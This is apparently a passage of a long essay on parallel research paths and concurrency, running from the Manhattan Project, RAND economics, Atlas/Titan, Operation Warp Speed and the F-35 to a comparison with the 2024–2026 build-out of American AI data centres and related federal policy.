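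The Soviet Union and Britain both tested plutonium bombs first. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb that used enriched uranium in October 1951, more than two years after its first plutonium bomb. A diffusion plant enriched the uranium to about 75 per cent, then an electromagnetic plant took it to 90 per cent, the same order as at Oak Ridge. Britain's diffusion plant at Capenhurst dates from 1953, after the country's first bomb test. These dates fit the estimates above, in which relying on plutonium alone adds almost no delay and relying on diffusion alone adds the most.

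The comparison with the Soviet programme is a poor test of how much time the American method saved, because too many other things differed. Spies had supplied details of the American bomb and plants, which should have made the Soviet programme faster than it would otherwise have been. But the German invasion had wrecked much of Soviet industry, and the programme was short of uranium at first. Soviet managers also rushed construction and overlapped their work, so their four years do not show how long it would have taken to do the work carefully, one step at a time.

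Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but knew much less about Hanford, and a 1946 American law cut off further help. It also had far less money and industry to spare, and ran its programme as a civil project on Civil Service salaries. The programme took 69 months, probably more because of low urgency and scarce resources than because of any technical difficulty.

Even so, the Soviet figure gives some reason to think that the estimates for a slower Hanford are realistic. Those estimates would have put the first American test 40 or 57 months after December 1942, and the Soviet test came after 48 months. The Soviet case also shows that little of Hanford's speed came from having a proven design to copy. DuPont took just over a year to dig, build and start each of its second and third reactors, with crews and suppliers that had already built one. Soviet engineers had stolen information, but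 they still had to find the uranium, purify the graphite and train the workers.

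## Parallel development in economic theory and in later crash programmes

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, used the Manhattan Project as evidence in an argument about how to develop weapons. As Lenfle recounts, the Air Force was trying to specify entire systems before development began. The economists thought that early estimates were too unreliable for this and that paying for several approaches at once was not necessarily wasteful.

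### Learning cheaply and dropping the losers

Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies, most of them military. Unlike most bridges, fighter aircraft seldom turned out as their engineers had planned. Of six then-recent fighters, four ended up with different engines from those planned and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one kept both its planned technology and role.

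Klein argued that how a planner should handle this uncertainty depends on when it clears up. If the only way to find out whether an engine works is by paying for its whole development, the planner may as well pick the most promising design. But testing an early model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5–15 million and gave a much better forecast than a paper design, although problems could still turn up after $150 million had been spent. A planner could therefore test early models of several engines and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stage.

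Klein checked this against 35 forecasts of completion dates from eight missile programmes. The errors shrank fairly steadily as work went on, though in one programme the forecasts at first got worse. Preliminary results from 71 cost estimates showed much the same pattern. The samples are small, but they support the claim that developers learn a good deal before they have spent most of the money.

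Klein's colleague Richard Nelson modelled the idea mathematically in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He favoured parallel paths when the technical advance is large, when nobody can tell which approach is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. According to RAND's summary of the paper, a developer in a hurry should run more projects and spend faster on each.

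The Manhattan Project met only the first two of these conditions. Its leaders could not test each process cheaply before choosing, because pilot plants would have taken months, so they paid for full-scale plants. They therefore got most of their information at the expensive stage, when Klein's argument for starting several approaches is weakest, and the case for their decision rests almost entirely on the value of saving time.

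### How many paths to run

In a 1961 paper, Nelson worked through an example that Scherer later re-examined. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 per cent chance of proving to be a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months to make it work. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once and finishes a good one if it has one. The last column below adds $1 million for every month the fighter takes.

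| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost, $ million | Expected time, months | Cost including delay, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the second often lets the Air Force avoid finishing a poor design. Further prototypes save more time but raise the cost. The second prototype saves 7.2 months, the third 4.3, the fourth 2.6 and the fifth 1.6. RAND's research similarly found that, in general, extra paths add little beyond three or four. Lenfle traces that finding to a 1960 book on defence economics by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean.

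More than three or four paths can be worthwhile if time is valuable enough. On Nelson's figures, a fourth prototype pays for itself if a month saved is worth more than about $2.2 million, and a fifth if it is worth more than about $4.8 million. In a major war a month can be worth far more than that, so even a small time saving could justify another path, provided there were workers and materials for it.

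Nelson did not consider trying prototypes one after another. Scherer calculated that if the Air Force built a second prototype only when the first was unsatisfactory, and a third only when the second was too, the expected cost would fall to $80.4 million but the expected time would rise to 65.7 months. Building three at once is better only if saving a month is worth more than about $540,000.

### Buying time

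Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer had described the choice more generally in a 1962 book on weapons buying. A developer can save time by adding staff, by starting one test before all the results of the previous one are in, or by pursuing several approaches in parallel. Each further month saved costs more than the last, so the developer should keep shortening the schedule until saving another month would cost more than it is worth.

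Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the Air Force's ballistic-missile programme, denied that there was such a trade-off, telling an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Speeding up a very slow project can save money because it shortens the time spent paying for staff and overheads. In Nelson's table, Schriever's claim also holds for the step from one prototype to two, but not for the later rows.

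Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, examined searches with many candidates, such as the 1,600 filament materials that Thomas Edison is supposed to have tested. If each approach has a 5 per cent chance of working, a developer must try about 60 to be 95 per cent sure of a success. Trying all 60 at once is quickest but most expensive. If the trials can be spread over six periods, the cheapest schedule is to try 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17, because an early success makes the later trials unnecessary. This is only 3.3 per cent cheaper than the simpler schedule of ten per period.

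Scherer's 2011 paper added a harder case, in which each trial has a 1 per cent chance of success and costs $1,000, and a success earns $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance of success. If they can be spread over two years, planning for 174 and stopping early if one works is better. The chance of success rises to 83 per cent, and the expected wait rises from 1 year to 1.42. Profits improve substantially, but spreading the trials over a third or fourth year adds little more. Trying several paths at once and holding back a second group is therefore often better than a purely parallel search.

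Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, asked when project managers should start a parallel effort and how long they should keep it going. They studied actual projects and ran computer simulations. They found that managers could collect the cost and timing data needed to decide, and suggested that ignoring the data was expensive.

### The wait for the fastest path

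A simple model shows how parallel paths provide the insurance against delay that Conant wanted in 1942. Suppose that each path's delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12 months, and that the delays are independent. The chance that one path is more than t months late is 1 − t/12. The chance that all n paths are more than t months late is:

(1 − t/12)ⁿ

Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 12 gives the expected wait for the first path to finish:

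12/(n + 1) months

One path takes 6 months on average, two take 4 and three take 3. The gains shrink quickly, as they do in Nelson's example.

The formula depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that half of the possible delay has a common cause, such as a shortage of machinists, and hits every path equally. Each path then has a shared delay of 0 to 6 months plus its own delay of 0 to 6 months. The expected wait becomes:

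3 + 6/(n + 1) months

Adding paths cannot bring this below three months. The paths may also slow one another down by competing for the same suppliers. The last column below shows the result if each added path delays all of them by another half a month.

| Paths | Independent delays | Half the delay shared | Half shared, and paths compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
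| 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Parallel paths save half as much time when their delays share causes. If the paths also compete for the same suppliers, five are no faster than one. The half-month is an invented figure, but the Manhattan Project did face this problem. Allis-Chalmers made both the magnet coils that failed at Y-12 and the pumps that arrived late at K-25, and Thordarson Electric had so many top-priority orders from the project that it could not rank them.

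People can also be a shared cause. Scherer warned in 1966 that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to follow the ideas its senior professionals favour. His example was the Air Force's early preference for heat sinks, masses of metal that absorb heat, to protect warheads re-entering the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project was less exposed to this risk because its methods came from rival laboratories in New York, Berkeley and Chicago, each led by someone who believed in that laboratory's method.

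### Adding, combining and switching

The economists treated parallel paths as competitors, one of which would win. Nelson (1959), in a survey of research on invention, applied this view to the atomic project. He wrote that electromagnetic separation, once thought unpromising, had produced the material for the first bombs, while gaseous diffusion, the early favourite, "did not produce appreciable quantities" of uranium-235 until after the war. But the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was enriching feed for the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, from the spring of 1945, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

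Lenfle argued in 2011 that this literature had missed what the project's leaders did when their plans went wrong. In the summer of 1944 they added thermal diffusion, which they had earlier rejected. They combined the three uranium plants in series. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer moved most of the staff from the plutonium gun to implosion, which had been the backup design. None of these decisions was a choice of one winner from a list fixed at the start.

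The move to implosion also shows how a manager can drop one approach while keeping the option to resume it. On 18 July 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that work on purifying plutonium for the gun should stop at once, but in a way that would let the laboratory resume it within the next month and lose no more than a month. The measurements that had ruled out the gun were new, and he allowed that his physicists might have misread them.

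The project could combine its uranium plants because each raised the share of uranium-235 in the uranium it received, so one plant's product could be the next plant's raw material. Chemists had to convert the fluoride from the diffusion plants into a chloride for the calutrons, but neither process needed a new design. Lenfle compares this to modular products, whose parts fit together because their makers have agreed on the connections. K-25 could not use Hanford's plutonium, so the uranium and plutonium paths remained separate. Similarly, engineers cannot usually combine two half-finished jet engines into one good engine.

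The correction is sound, but Lenfle dates the change too late and probably overstates its effect. In August 1943 the Army was already counting on combining two plants. Lenfle writes that combining the processes very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb. Y-12 alone would probably have produced enough uranium for a bomb about two to four months later. The time saved was a large gain in wartime, but the uranium path would have survived without it.

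Lenfle adds the condition that somebody must understand all the paths and have the authority to move people and money between them, as Groves and Oppenheimer did. Competing companies that keep their results secret cannot move people and money in this way, even if their products would fit together.

### Atlas and Titan

The Air Force's long-range missile programme was the first large one to deliberately copy the Manhattan Project's parallel approach. The Army Air Forces had 12 guided-missile projects in 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*. One of them, Convair's ballistic missile MX-774, lost most of its government money after a year, while the Air Force kept funding jet-powered missiles such as Snark. Dropping a path early costs little, but in this case the Air Force dropped the one that later succeeded. Convair continued at its own expense, and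 its missile became Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile.

On 14 May 1954 the Air Force gave the Atlas missile its highest development priority, according to the service's official history by Neufeld (1990). Atlas had a steel skin so thin that it kept its shape only under gas pressure, and some engineers feared that it would crumple when the engines fired. In July the Air Force's scientific advisers recommended a second missile as a hedge. The National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs* recounts that the Air Force hired the Glenn L. Martin Company in October 1955 to build it. The second missile, Titan, had two stages and a conventional frame.

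Schriever hired separate contractors for the guidance, engines, nose cone and airframe of Atlas and of Titan, so that no one firm's failure could stop both missiles. Neufeld, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency*, writes that Schriever "borrowed a page from the Manhattan Project". Firms that had been developing reserve components for Atlas generally moved to Titan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This was the kind of switch Lenfle describes, and it was easy with missile parts since, as Klein joked, one could define a missile as a system made mainly of components developed for other missiles.

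Schriever also overlapped development, production and base construction. Atlas missiles failed repeatedly, and the fifth explosion in a row came six months before the missile was due to enter service, according to another Air & Space Forces Magazine article. The U.S. Space Force dates Atlas's operational status to a launch on 9 September 1959, a little over five years after the priority decision. The Air Force was still flight-testing the first version of Titan eleven months later.

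Titan was therefore a backup that the Air Force never needed, because the fear about Atlas's skin proved unfounded. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, had called the two missiles redundant in 1956 and proposed cancelling one. In hindsight Quarles looks right that Atlas did not need a backup, but nobody knew that when he made the proposal, since Atlas did not fly successfully until December 1957. Trevor Gardner, the official who had pushed the missile programme through, had also argued that competition would save time, but we cannot tell from the dates whether it did.

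Atlas and Titan shared a more serious weakness, their liquid fuel, which according to Air Force Global Strike Command made them dangerous, expensive to maintain and hard to deploy. Building Titan alongside Atlas protected the Air Force against a bad airframe but not against the drawbacks of liquid fuel. The solid-fuel Minuteman began to reach its base in July 1962, and the Air Force had retired Atlas and the first Titan by 1965. A later Titan with storable fuel stayed in service much longer.

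Schwiebert, an Air Force historian, put the cost of the whole ballistic-missile effort at about $17 billion over ten years. Adjusted for inflation, that is about five times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but it covers several missiles and their bases.

RAND's economists favoured Schriever's use of parallel paths but, unlike him, wanted thorough testing before production began, according to Acquisition Talk. The Manhattan Project had combined parallel paths with concurrency, which means starting production before testing is finished. Parallel paths guard against choosing a bad design, while concurrency saves time if the design is good and makes a bad one more expensive.

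### Vaccines made before the trials ended

In 2020 the US government again used parallel development and early manufacture, this time against COVID-19. Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May, backed six vaccines of three types, with two companies working on each type. It also paid companies to make doses "at risk", that is, before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. The main contracts signed by the end of August came to about $10.8 billion.

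| Vaccine | Type | US contracts by August 2020, $ billion | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Messenger RNA | 1.95 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | 2.5 | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless carrier virus | 1.5 | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | 13 July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless carrier virus | Up to 1.2 | None |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | Up to 2.1 | None |

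The first two vaccines to finish both used the newest technology, which no regulator had ever approved for general use. If the government had backed only protein vaccines, the most familiar technology, it would have waited until 2022, assuming those companies kept to the same dates. The government carried less of the risk on Pfizer's vaccine than on the other five, because Pfizer paid for its own development and its contract obliged the government to pay only for doses that regulators authorised.

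Manufacturing before authorisation saved several months. In early 2021 a batch of Pfizer's vaccine took about 110 days to make. If the company had started its first batch on the day of authorisation, even with its factories already built, the first doses would have arrived around the end of March 2021 instead of in December 2020. The programme still missed its goal of having 300 million doses by January 2021, because companies found it hard to scale up production.

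The six contracts cost little compared with waiting. One per cent of American output for a month was worth about $17 billion, more than all of them combined. By Peck and Scherer's rule, the government could have justified spending more.

The paths were not independent, however. All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein on the virus, so if that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed. Earlier research on related viruses had made it a promising target. Companies also competed for the same filters, bags and glass vials, and officials put priority ratings on their orders, much as the Manhattan District had done. At a Baltimore factory making ingredients for two of the vaccines, material for AstraZeneca's contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

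These vaccines also differed from the bomb in that a second success was nearly as useful as the first. Each additional working vaccine meant more doses, and Scherer had shown that parallel paths are a better investment when additional successes are also valuable. The uranium plants had the same advantage once the Army joined them.

### When concurrency failed

The F-35 fighter programme began with parallel development. Boeing and Lockheed Martin each built and flew demonstration aircraft, and the Pentagon chose Lockheed's in October 2001. It began ordering production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely started. Testing continued to reveal faults, which mechanics had to correct in aircraft the services had already bought. In 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

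The GAO reported in 2013 that refitting the aircraft in the first ten annual orders would cost about $1.7 billion, less than half a per cent of a programme then priced at around $400 billion. More seriously, the overlap did not deliver a usable aircraft early. In 2001 the services had expected their first operational squadrons between 2010 and 2012, but the Marine Corps declared the first squadron ready only in July 2015. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024.

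A rough rule shows when overlapping is worth it. Suppose that it saves s months if all goes well, that each month is worth v dollars, and that there is a chance p of a fault that costs R dollars to correct and takes d months. The overlap pays if:

v × (s − p × d) > p × R

At Hanford, saving a month was enormously valuable, and when xenon stopped the B Reactor, operators could load spare tubes that DuPont had already built in. The F-35 had no deadline that made a month especially valuable, and the aircraft was so complicated that faults were almost certain to appear. Every aircraft bought before a fault came to light also raised the repair bill. If corrections take longer than the time that overlapping development with production could have saved, the overlap can lose money even if repairs are free.

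Later managers mostly favoured caution. Lenfle and Loch point out in *Lost Roots* that project management came to be taught as a sequence of phases, with the project clearly defined at the outset and a formal decision at the end of each phase. The early projects that project managers regard as the origin of their discipline had not worked this way.

### The programmes people remember

All this theory relies on famous successes, and the Manhattan Project is famous because it worked. If crash programmes usually fail and only the successes are written about, readers will greatly overestimate the method. RAND's research had a similar weakness. Klein and his colleagues began their study of how companies managed development with the most successful firms, because those were the most willing to share information.

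From 1946 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. It backed two engine designs in parallel. General Electric's heated air directly in the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the air. President Kennedy cancelled the work in March 1961, before a nuclear engine had powered any aircraft in flight. Both designs needed enough shielding to protect the crew without making the aircraft too heavy, so developing a second engine did not protect the programme against the main difficulty.

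The objection applies most strongly to claims about how often crash programmes succeed, because nobody has a complete list of them and a handful of cases is too few to estimate a success rate. It applies less to the arithmetic of waiting times, which would be the same if the bomb had failed, though only experience can show how independent delays are in real projects.

The objection does not rule out comparisons within a single programme either. The Manhattan Project's records cover the centrifuge, the abandoned nickel-mesh barrier and the plutonium gun as well as the methods that worked, and its leaders wrote down their estimates of the odds before they knew the result. The vaccine programme is an even cleaner test because the government chose all six candidates before their large trials had produced results. Three had US authorisation within ten months of the programme's announcement, and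 two never received it.

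## The AI data-centre build-out compared with 1942–1945

Since 2024 American officials have repeatedly called for a Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence, or announced that one had begun. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed such a programme to develop AI at least as capable as people. Tong's Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reports that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. In 2025 Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, wrote that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports. Private companies were already running that race. In November 2025 the White House made the same comparison for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, according to Science|Business' *As Trump launches the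 Genesis Mission, experts ask*.

In these uses, the name "Manhattan Project" stands for urgency and national effort, and has little to do with building rival plants in parallel. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", but Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a team of four people who would coordinate federal work on AI.

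### Epoch AI's estimate of July 2025

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculated what a national AI project could achieve by the end of 2027. They wrote the article for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips and spend a share of GDP similar to the peak share spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

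The Manhattan Project's peak was 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in 2025. Apollo's was 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion, and Berg and Ho used the larger figure. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performed about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations a second for each dollar of its price. They assumed that chips would take 80 per cent of the money and improve by 30 per cent per dollar each year. After three years of buying, the project would train one AI model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. Less precise arithmetic would double the output:

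0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

At the Manhattan Project's own share of GDP, the result would be half as large.

Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, which gave US hardware spending of about $230 billion a year and a stock equivalent to 27 million H100s. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the largest training run then known and 10,000 times the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They thought a national project could bring training on this scale forward by about two years.

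Berg and Ho estimated the power needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use. Power stations of over 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho expected the government to concentrate that capacity in one place and speed up its construction. They concluded that chips would run short before power did.

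The figure of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho list 40 per cent utilisation among their assumptions for power, but a chip working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed can still draw most of its full power. Without that reduction the figure would be 18.5 gigawatts, which is still only about 3 per cent of the average load on the American grid, based on a later comparison by Epoch AI (2025). Oak Ridge used 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity at its wartime peak.

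Berg and Ho cautioned that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but also cut off its chips, and that heavy buying could raise prices. They also noted that researchers scale up through a series of trial runs, each of which depends on the last. If those trials are on the critical path, extra chips would save less time than the calculation implies.

### What companies had built by November 2026

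Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). They expected to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, and spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Adding SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings the 2026 total to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026).

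Those totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI. A better figure for comparison comes from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), which estimates that AI-related investment inside the United States was about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That matches Apollo's peak and is twice the Manhattan Project's. The estimate includes all spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, some of which may be unrelated to AI. Much of the hardware also comes from abroad. Even the computers that the United States imports from Mexico mostly contain Taiwanese chips, according to Apricitas, an economics newsletter.

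Epoch AI tracks the largest sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, and converts their different chips into equivalent numbers of H100s.

| Date | Site with the most computing capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
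| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| 27 February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| 28 May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| 1 July 2026 (forecast) | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1,100,000 |

The ranking by power is different. In November 2026, New Carlisle had about 1,037 megawatts available for its computers, Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). New Carlisle's capacity was more than three times the 310 megawatts that equipment at Oak Ridge could deliver. Epoch expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

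No tracked site comes close to the size of the one that Berg and Ho imagined. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch expects the leading site at the start of 2028 to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the 27 million at Berg and Ho's imagined site. OpenAI's Stargate programme has about seven gigawatts planned, but across several sites.

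Companies have reached the level of spending that Berg and Ho assumed, but they have not pooled their chips. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five. Some rivals rent chips to one another, and Epoch lists Anthropic as a user of both Colossus sites.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would pass one gigawatt, including cooling and other overheads, between January and July 2026. At least three had done so by November, based on Epoch's usual allowance for overheads. Some sites were late. In early April, Colossus 2, which was due in February, had only about half the computing capacity expected for July. Epoch has also moved its completion date for Fairwater in Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

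### Fitting out a building and starting from farmland

Colossus 1, which xAI built in just over four months, is the usual example of a data centre built quickly. According to Berg and Ho, 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. But xAI installed the cluster in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, so it spent most of the four months fitting out an existing building. Epoch AI allows 150 days for the same stage elsewhere, from a finished roof to first operation. By that measure xAI saved about a month, though 100,000 chips was an unusually large cluster to install in that time. Similarly, the thermal-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge started up in 69 days because a power station already stood beside it.

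The data-centre site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was corn and soybean fields in early 2024, and by late 2025 its first seven buildings were drawing about 525 megawatts, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

| Work | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Fitting out an existing building (Colossus 1) | Just over 4 months |
| Farmland to seven working buildings (New Carlisle) | Under 2 years |
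| Start of construction to one gigawatt (sites tracked in 2025) | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Power station of more than 3 gigawatts | About 5 years |
| Chip factory (TSMC's first in Arizona) | About 3½ years |

Data centres go up faster than the industries that supply them can expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Memory is also scarce. The Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as "becoming a binding constraint". Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate production of this memory.

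### Queues, permits and voters

In 1942 a customer could not get ahead of other war orders by paying more, whereas an AI company usually can. But large gas turbines and transformers have had years-long waiting lists, and new turbine factories take time to build even when buyers pay more. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October 2026 because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

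Data centres and power stations need electricians and pipefitters, two of the trades that ran short at Oak Ridge and Hanford. During the war, the War Manpower Commission ordered employers to release machinists. No official can do that today with electricians or pipefitters, though companies can attract them with higher wages.

The government now treats the power supply very differently. In 1944 it ordered Bonneville to supply Hanford before any other customer in an emergency. An order of October 2026 has nearly the opposite effect, letting an electricity distributor move large customers onto back-up power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Congress and the White House have also tried to stop data centres passing their grid costs on to other customers (Patel, 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*).

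Another federal policy may lengthen the queues. An August 2026 order blocks some foreign-made grid equipment (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). The American grid depends heavily on foreign equipment, much of it Chinese, according to POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026).

Companies can shorten the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but they then need air permits. xAI ran portable gas turbines at Colossus 1 before the county issued permits for them, and residents and environmental groups objected.

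The wartime Army could take land and remove the people who lived on it. On 3 November 2026, American voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. It is too early to tell how much construction the votes will delay, because companies may find other towns willing to accept the data centres.

### What the Defense Production Act can do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 keeps part of the wartime system. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Officials can still put priority ratings and delivery dates on orders. Title III lets the government expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies.

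Congress let the Act's other wartime powers lapse in 1953, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) told a House committee. These were the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, and settle labour disputes. Berg and Ho were therefore wrong to suggest that a national project could use the Act to requisition electricity from nearby power stations.

An AI company's order for turbines is not a federal contract, so the government would probably have to bring it into a defence programme before giving it a priority rating. The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that getting it by other means would seriously disrupt the civilian market. Groves's officers, by contrast, issued their own AAA ratings and reported them within a day. An American rating also does not bind a memory factory in Korea or a chip factory in Taiwan.

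Even without these legal limits, priority ratings would probably help AI companies less than they helped the bomb project. The Manhattan Project was small enough that factories could usually fill its orders first and still serve most other customers. AI companies are already the main buyers of the most advanced chips and memory, so giving them all a top rating would leave their orders in much the same sequence. This happened at Thordarson Electric when every branch of the bomb project held an AAA rating. Ratings could help more with transformers, which many other customers also buy, but those customers would then wait longer.

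The Act has also been an unreliable tool. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and most of its powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A House bill would extend them to 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the government was still using the Act's money in October 2026, including for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Boudreau's *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) reports that the Energy Department was also using it to get more from the existing grid. Such subsidies may eventually add capacity, but they do not move an order up a manufacturer's queue.

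### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The mission's central platform connects government supercomputers, laboratories and data with AI systems.

In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The Energy Department also cites over $800 million from outside partners. The federal $5 billion is less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, and adjusting for inflation since 1996 would make the share smaller. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $5 billion every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

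The first 278 Genesis Mission projects came from a $293 million call for proposals. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Twelve larger awards, worth $159 million, followed in October. They include a computer model of an experimental fusion machine, a database of RNA structures, and software to design and run particle accelerators, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

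Most of this work produces software, data and research methods. The White House said that the data and computing power the mission needs already exist in federal laboratories and agencies. The clearest exception is a plan for four agencies to build autonomous laboratories, where robots run experiments that AI helps to choose. The White House did not give a separate budget for new facilities, so their share of the $5 billion is unknown. It may also be hard to tell how much of the money is new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

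The Genesis Mission has so far concentrated on research and software, and private companies have done most of the large-scale building. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants the government to go further. Its *AI-for-Science* argues that the Manhattan Project "didn't stop at figuring out the equations".

### Copies at private expense

AI companies use several kinds of chip, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's, but all these chips already work, unlike the Army's uranium processes in 1942. Most new data centres are therefore closer to copies of a working design than to parallel paths. For example, Amazon plans 23 more buildings at New Carlisle after the first seven. The nearest wartime counterpart to such projects is K-27, whose completion dates also depended mainly on deliveries of heavy electrical equipment.

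The main uncertainty is whether customers will pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the data centres. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Berg and Ho spread the cost of such hardware evenly over four years, whereas K-25 enriched uranium until 1964. Under the four-year schedule, a gigawatt of idle chips loses about $625 million of its value every month. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to hurry, even without a war, and to avoid buying chips long before the power is ready.

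Private companies also have to keep their investors willing to pay. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about this spending. Groves did not face that kind of scrutiny, since most members of Congress voted for the Manhattan Project's money without knowing what it was for.

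## Whether AI could build laboratories and plants faster by the same means

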